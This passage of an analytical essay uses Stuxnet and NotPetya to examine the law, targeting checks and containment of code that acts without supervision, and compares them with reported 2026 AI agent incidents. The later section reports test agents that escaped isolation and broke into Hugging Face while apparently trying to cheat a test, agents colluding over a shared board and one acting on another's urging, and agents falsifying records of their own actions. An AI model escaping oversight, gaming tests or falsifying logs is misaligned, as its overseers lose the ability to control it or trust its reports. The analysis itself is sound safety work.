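Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one, and Stuxnet's autonomy made this duty difficult to meet. Its makers could not see in time that the code had matched the wrong target, or stop it on an infected controller. They could meet the duty only in advance, by writing good tests for the code to identify its target. An artillery crew can't call back a shell either, but it lands within a minute or so, while the facts the crew relied on are still fresh. Stuxnet's makers had to judge conditions up to three years ahead, at plants they had never heard of.

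### Proportionality before release

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The test is what a reasonable attacker would have expected when deciding to attack, so the actual outcome doesn't determine whether the decision was lawful. The lack of confirmed physical damage outside Iran supports a forecast that Stuxnet would cause little such damage, but it doesn't prove that its makers had made one.

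A forecast would have required estimating how many computers the worm would reach and how likely each infection was to end in damage. The makers could limit the likelihood of damage with the target check and the trigger, but they had little control over how far the worm spread, as the uneven spread of the 2010 versions showed. Expected damage is the product of the two estimates, so the size of the spread matters even when the target check is narrow. If, to use invented numbers, one infection in 10,000 led to a damaged plant, a worm that stayed on 100 computers would probably harm nobody, while one that reached 100,000 would be expected to damage ten plants.

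The expected civilian harm has to be weighed against the advantage the makers expected, which was presumably a large and lasting setback to Iran's programme. Given an aim of that size and a low expected rate of damage per infection, the operation would probably have passed the proportionality test. The test is lenient because it prohibits only excessive civilian harm, and the law doesn't specify how much damage, such as broken pumps, would be excessive for destroying a thousand centrifuges.

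### Who answers for a wrong match?

Suppose a copy descended from the April 2010 release reaches a European factory in January 2011, and the factory's converters happen to satisfy both the target check and the trigger. About three weeks later, the code speeds up the motors and some of them fail. By then the makers have lost their servers, and nobody on their side has heard of the factory.

The delay changes little in law. A state is responsible for what its agencies do, even when they exceed their instructions. That includes the effects of software an agency wrote and released, even if the code selected the factory by itself. If two states built the worm together, the injured country could hold each of them responsible. The attackers' mistake might affect which rule they had broken, since some lawyers doubt that accidental damage counts as a use of force, but the damage would probably still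 violate the injured country's sovereignty.

Getting an answer from that state is much harder. The factory's government would have to prove who released the worm, and neither the United States nor Israel had acknowledged Stuxnet by 2024. States also tend to settle such cases without conceding the legal question. In 1988 an American warship mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and killed 290 people. Although it was clear within hours whose missile it was, the United States agreed to compensate the families only eight years later, and it accepted no legal liability.

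Holding an individual responsible would be even harder. The contractor whose laptop carried the worm into the factory knew nothing about it. A programmer or an officer could face a war crimes charge only if there was an armed conflict. Even then, the prosecution would normally have to prove intent or knowledge, and someone who sincerely believed that the checks would work had neither. For conventional weapons, a U.S. Department of Defense directive calls a strike of this kind an "unintended engagement" and places the duty of care on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon. That suggests whoever approved the release would be responsible, but the directive does not cover cyber operations.

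The strongest case for personal responsibility concerns the White House decision, reported by Sanger, to continue the operation after officials learned the worm had spread. A programmer in June 2009 could say he had not expected it to travel so far, but the officials at the meeting could not, and they may still have had time to recall the copies that were online.

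## What does Stuxnet show about code that acts without supervision?

Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, but nobody has confirmed that it damaged machinery outside Iran. Its makers controlled what the code did much better than where it spread. That makes the worm a useful precedent for other unsupervised code, including the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026. How far the precedent applies depends on whether people can read the code's rules and whether they can still reach it after release.

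### Strict about sabotage, loose about copying

The 1.x versions normally sabotaged a plant's motors only after the plant had passed the target check and met the trigger conditions. To copy itself, the worm needed little more than a Windows computer it could reach through a local network or portable drive, and a clock showing a date before 24 June 2012.

As far as anyone knows, the worm followed both conditions. But so many office computers could meet the copying condition that it did little to contain the worm.

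The makers could not have applied the target check to copying as well, because the worm might have to pass through a contractor's laptop and several office computers to reach an enrichment plant, and those computers would fail the check. The makers had a good description of the plant's equipment, but they couldn't describe the computers in between because they didn't know which ones the worm would pass through.

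Stuxnet 0.5 was stricter about both, but it depended on someone to bring an infected Step 7 project into the plant. If Langner is right that the attackers later lost their direct way of infecting authorised staff, they had to either loosen the copying condition or give up access to the plant. Anyone writing code that has to find its own way into a closed site will probably face a similar choice.

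The record also makes the sabotage condition look stricter than it was. Siemens counted 24 infections involving its automation software and no damaged plants. If these were 24 independent tests at ordinary sites, code that wrongly attacked 11.7 per cent of such sites would still have about a one in 20 chance of attacking none of them. The count therefore rules out only a very careless check. The code itself is better evidence, because researchers could read its rules and work out which plants would meet them.

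### Why the number of copies matters

If a program reaches N sites and wrongly attacks each with probability p, the expected number of wrong attacks is N × p. For Stuxnet, N would be the number of plants where the worm could examine a controller, which is far smaller than the number of infected computers. Nobody knows N or p, so the values below are invented and assume a p of 0.001, or one wrong attack per thousand sites.

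| Sites reached (N) | Expected wrong attacks (Np) | Chance of at least one, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 20,000 | 20 | Almost 100% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. If the spread grew a hundredfold, the makers would need a check a hundred times as accurate to keep the expected number at 0.02. They would also have to know before release that the spread would grow that much.

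The percentages in the last column are calculated as if errors at different sites were independent. This is a poor assumption for copies of the same program. If two factories have the same equipment and run it in the same way, the code will attack both or neither.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that the makers have overlooked a type of factory that accounts for a tenth of all sites. If they have, the code will attack every factory of that type. With 2,000 sites, the expected number of wrong attacks is 0.01 × 200 = 2, the same as in the table. But there is a 99 per cent chance of no wrong attacks and a 1 per cent chance of 200.

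The way Stuxnet handled units could make some slower motors look like centrifuges. Every copy had this flaw, so any plant that passed the target check and used such motors would have been at risk. A long period without incident at other kinds of plant would not have revealed it.

### Safeguards behind an air gap

Designers can limit unsupervised code in several ways, but some require a connection to the code after its release. An air gap rules those out unless someone carries messages across it.

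| Safeguard | Needs a link after release? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | No | A correct clock, and a date check in every part that can do harm |
| Copy limit | No | A good guess at how many steps the code needs to reach its target |
| Remote stop | Yes | Somebody who notices the problem and gives the order |
| Human confirmation | Yes, unless the person is on site | A person who understands what they are approving |

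An expiry date is the simplest of these safeguards, and an earlier one would have cut Stuxnet's spread considerably. The March 2010 version passed from the contractor Behpajooh to a larger network on 24 April 2010, and it could keep spreading from there for another 26 months. If the makers had set it to expire on 30 May, 90 days after they compiled it, that branch would have had only 36 days to spread. But the worm would also have had less time to reach Natanz.

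Stuxnet's cutoff dates limited its spread but did not stop the sabotage code on infected controllers. That code already counted frequency readings, so even without an outside connection it could also have counted its attacks and stopped after a set number.

Stuxnet limited how many computers each drive could infect, but not how many steps the worm could spread from the first computer. A step limit would have been possible, because each 1.x copy carried a log of every earlier computer in its chain. If each computer infected three others and the worm stopped after five steps, one release could reach at most 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364 computers.

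On a local network, one infected computer might infect dozens of others, so the makers would have needed to limit that number as well. They would also have had to guess how many steps separated the starting point from the target. If the right computer at Natanz had been six steps away, a limit of five steps would have spared thousands of other computers but also kept Stuxnet from reaching its target.

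Operators can stop code remotely only if they have a working link to each copy, and if the link fails, the code keeps running. Designers can instead make the code stop unless it regularly receives permission to continue, so that losing the link shuts it down. Behind an air gap, however, such a program would stop before it did anything, unless somebody kept bringing in new permissions.

Stopping code partway through a task can also do harm. Giuseppe Serio of the security firm Upstream says in Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior* that operators can't simply shut down a robot, vehicle or industrial machine during a critical task and may first have to bring it into a safe state. Stuxnet 0.5 would have posed the same problem in the middle of a valve attack, because stopping it safely would also have required reopening the valves.

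**Human confirmation.** Stuxnet's makers had time for a person to approve each attack, because the speed attack normally waited at least 13 days before it began. But they had no way to ask for approval. An insider could have given it on the spot only if that person understood the operation.

In network defence, by contrast, automated responses to threats were already too fast for people to observe or control in real time, Vignard wrote in 2017. A defender could make the software wait for approval, but the attack might succeed in the meantime.

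### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack of 27 June 2017 shows what can happen when code spreads past its apparent target without a check like Stuxnet's before it does harm. The attackers hid the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. Once inside a company, NotPetya copied itself across the network and encrypted the computers it reached. It demanded a ransom, but paying did not get the data back. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

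Like Stuxnet, NotPetya travelled through local networks and trusted connections between offices. It reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian operations and spread to other countries over the companies' own networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than ten billion dollars.

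Stuxnet left most infected computers working normally, whereas NotPetya usually made the computers it infected unusable within about an hour. NotPetya's p in the formula above was close to 1, so it damaged nearly as many sites as it reached. The short delay also left the attackers almost no time to stop it remotely, even if they had wanted to.

NotPetya did have one local safeguard. It would not run on a computer where it found a file with a particular name, so administrators could protect a machine by creating that file. Like Stuxnet's "do not infect" marker, the file helped only where somebody had put it in place beforehand.

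ESET found that the attackers' tampered version of the accounting program collected the official registration numbers of the companies that used it. The attackers could have used these numbers to choose which companies to damage, but researchers have found no sign that NotPetya checked them before destroying data.

But NotPetya's makers may have been content to hurt any company that did business in Ukraine, in which case the malware went less far beyond its target than it seems. NotPetya is therefore good evidence of what happens without a target check, but weaker evidence about whether its makers could have written one that worked.

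### AI agents that acted without an operator

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. Three reports from 2026 describe agents that did, or might soon do, some of what Stuxnet did without an operator.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, and many were working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI says the incident showed that agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

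In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported on agents that attackers run deliberately. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes one system from the report that turns newly released security fixes into attacks and launches them without human involvement. Google found it on an exposed server that also held stolen data. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that the data came from the system's attacks.

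Google's short notice *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* says autonomous attacks are already happening, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months. Both statements can be true if the system on the server automated only the break-in and people still handled other parts of the operation.

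The closest AI parallel to a worm is still experimental. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap household devices, but it does not show a small model doing this by itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the successful trials relied on a model running elsewhere that was too large for the target devices to hold.

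### Fixed rules and chosen steps

Stuxnet acted on a fixed list of conditions, so researchers could tell from its code what it would do at a given plant. An AI agent has no comparable list. Its developers can give it instructions and restrict its tools, but the model works out the steps.

Developers therefore have to rely much more on testing, but it takes many trials to show that an error is rare. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent attacks the wrong site less than once in 10,000 tries, they would need about 30,000 independent trials that resemble real use, with no errors.

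After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of hacking test. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The result is encouraging about those safeguards, but it also means that an error rate measured in one setting may be a poor guide to another.

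Agents running the same model can behave differently. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents rejected the attack as unethical and took no part, while others joined. Identical copies of Stuxnet could not have differed in this way if they encountered the same equipment and readings.

The agents' errors were still far from independent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI describes one agent that held back because the action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Stuxnet had a crude equivalent, a flag that let an attack on one controller start attacks on the others before their own counts had finished.

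Agents may also interfere with the means of supervising them. METR found that some had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. Stuxnet sent false readings to plant operators, but only because its makers had programmed it to. It could not rewrite its own expiry date. A safeguard that works on fixed code may need separate protection when an agent can look for ways around it.

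### Cutting off an agent

Operators can often stop an AI agent more easily than Stuxnet's makers could stop the worm. Many agents rely on a model in a data centre to choose their next steps, and whoever runs the model can stop an agent by refusing its requests. An air gap, which put Stuxnet beyond its makers' control, would also disable such an agent by cutting its connection to the model.

Somebody still has to decide to stop code that acts without supervision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later. It had largely died down by 13 July, after many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July.

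OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule addresses a problem common to this case and Stuxnet, which is that people could still have stopped some of the activity and chose not to. In 2010, White House officials reportedly knew that Stuxnet had spread and decided to continue.

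Whether anyone can cut an agent off also depends on who runs the model. The system that Google found used both hosted and local models, so a hosting company could have disabled only part of it. Criminals also steal access to hosted models. Help Net Security describes a case in which a network of hijacked computers made millions of requests in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the stolen credentials.

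A small model that copied itself from device to device would remove this option. The program would carry the model with it, as Stuxnet carried its rules, and Zhou and Freeman note that it would have no central point to shut off. They expect the number of copies to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days. At an invented rate of one doubling every three days, one copy would become 100,000 in about 50 days unless something stopped it.

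Current hardware makes that unlikely. Tom's Hardware reports that 15 cheap television boxes working together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. Zhou and Freeman think that if small models improve at their historical rate, they could match the ability shown in the pair's successful trials by the end of 2026, but a model that capable would still need devices that could run it fast enough.

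### Would AI-guided weapons move only as intended?

In *Hands-Off Weaponry Requires Hands-On Planning*, Sherman and Jordan-Zoob expect AI to solve the problem of unwanted spread. They contrast Stuxnet, which reached devices its makers did not intend to harm, with future AI cyber weapons that "will move only as intended". They also predict that these weapons will remain silent and that their makers will be very hard to identify.

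AI could plausibly improve the target check. Unlike Stuxnet 0.5, a program that could interpret what it found might still recognise an enrichment plant whose layout had changed. It might also detect that it was in a cement plant and delete itself. This would reduce p in the formula.

AI guidance would do less to limit how many computers a worm infects. Stuxnet's copying rules mostly worked as written, but its makers had not foreseen how many computers would satisfy them. An AI-guided worm looking for a plant with an isolated network would still have to pass through computers its makers knew nothing about. It would have to guess which laptop might lead to the target, and each wrong guess would put another copy on a stranger's network.

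The July 2026 incident is more direct evidence against the prediction. OpenAI intended its agents to work separately inside isolated systems, but hundreds of them worked together and outside those systems. These were test agents running with reduced safeguards, so they may be a poor guide to how a carefully built weapon would behave. Still, OpenAI had designed both the test and the isolation, and it had far more access to its agents than an attacker would have to code inside an enemy's plant.

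Google's findings don't support the prediction that such attacks will be silent either, at least for now. Help Net Security reports that, according to Google, current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* adds that, by Google's account, invented details and noisy behaviour can make the tools unreliable. Google expects them to become stealthier. But a stealthier weapon would not necessarily be easier to control, and if it spread to the wrong place, its makers and victims would take longer to find out.

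Sherman and Jordan-Zoob themselves give reasons to doubt that AI-guided weapons would go only where their makers intended. They describe the algorithms behind many machine-learning models as black boxes, warn that attackers can deceive them, and ask what will happen when one of these weapons makes a mistake. Before releasing Stuxnet, its makers could have worked out which kinds of factory would pass its check, though not which factories it would reach. The makers of an AI-guided weapon might not be able to predict which targets it would select or which places it would reach.
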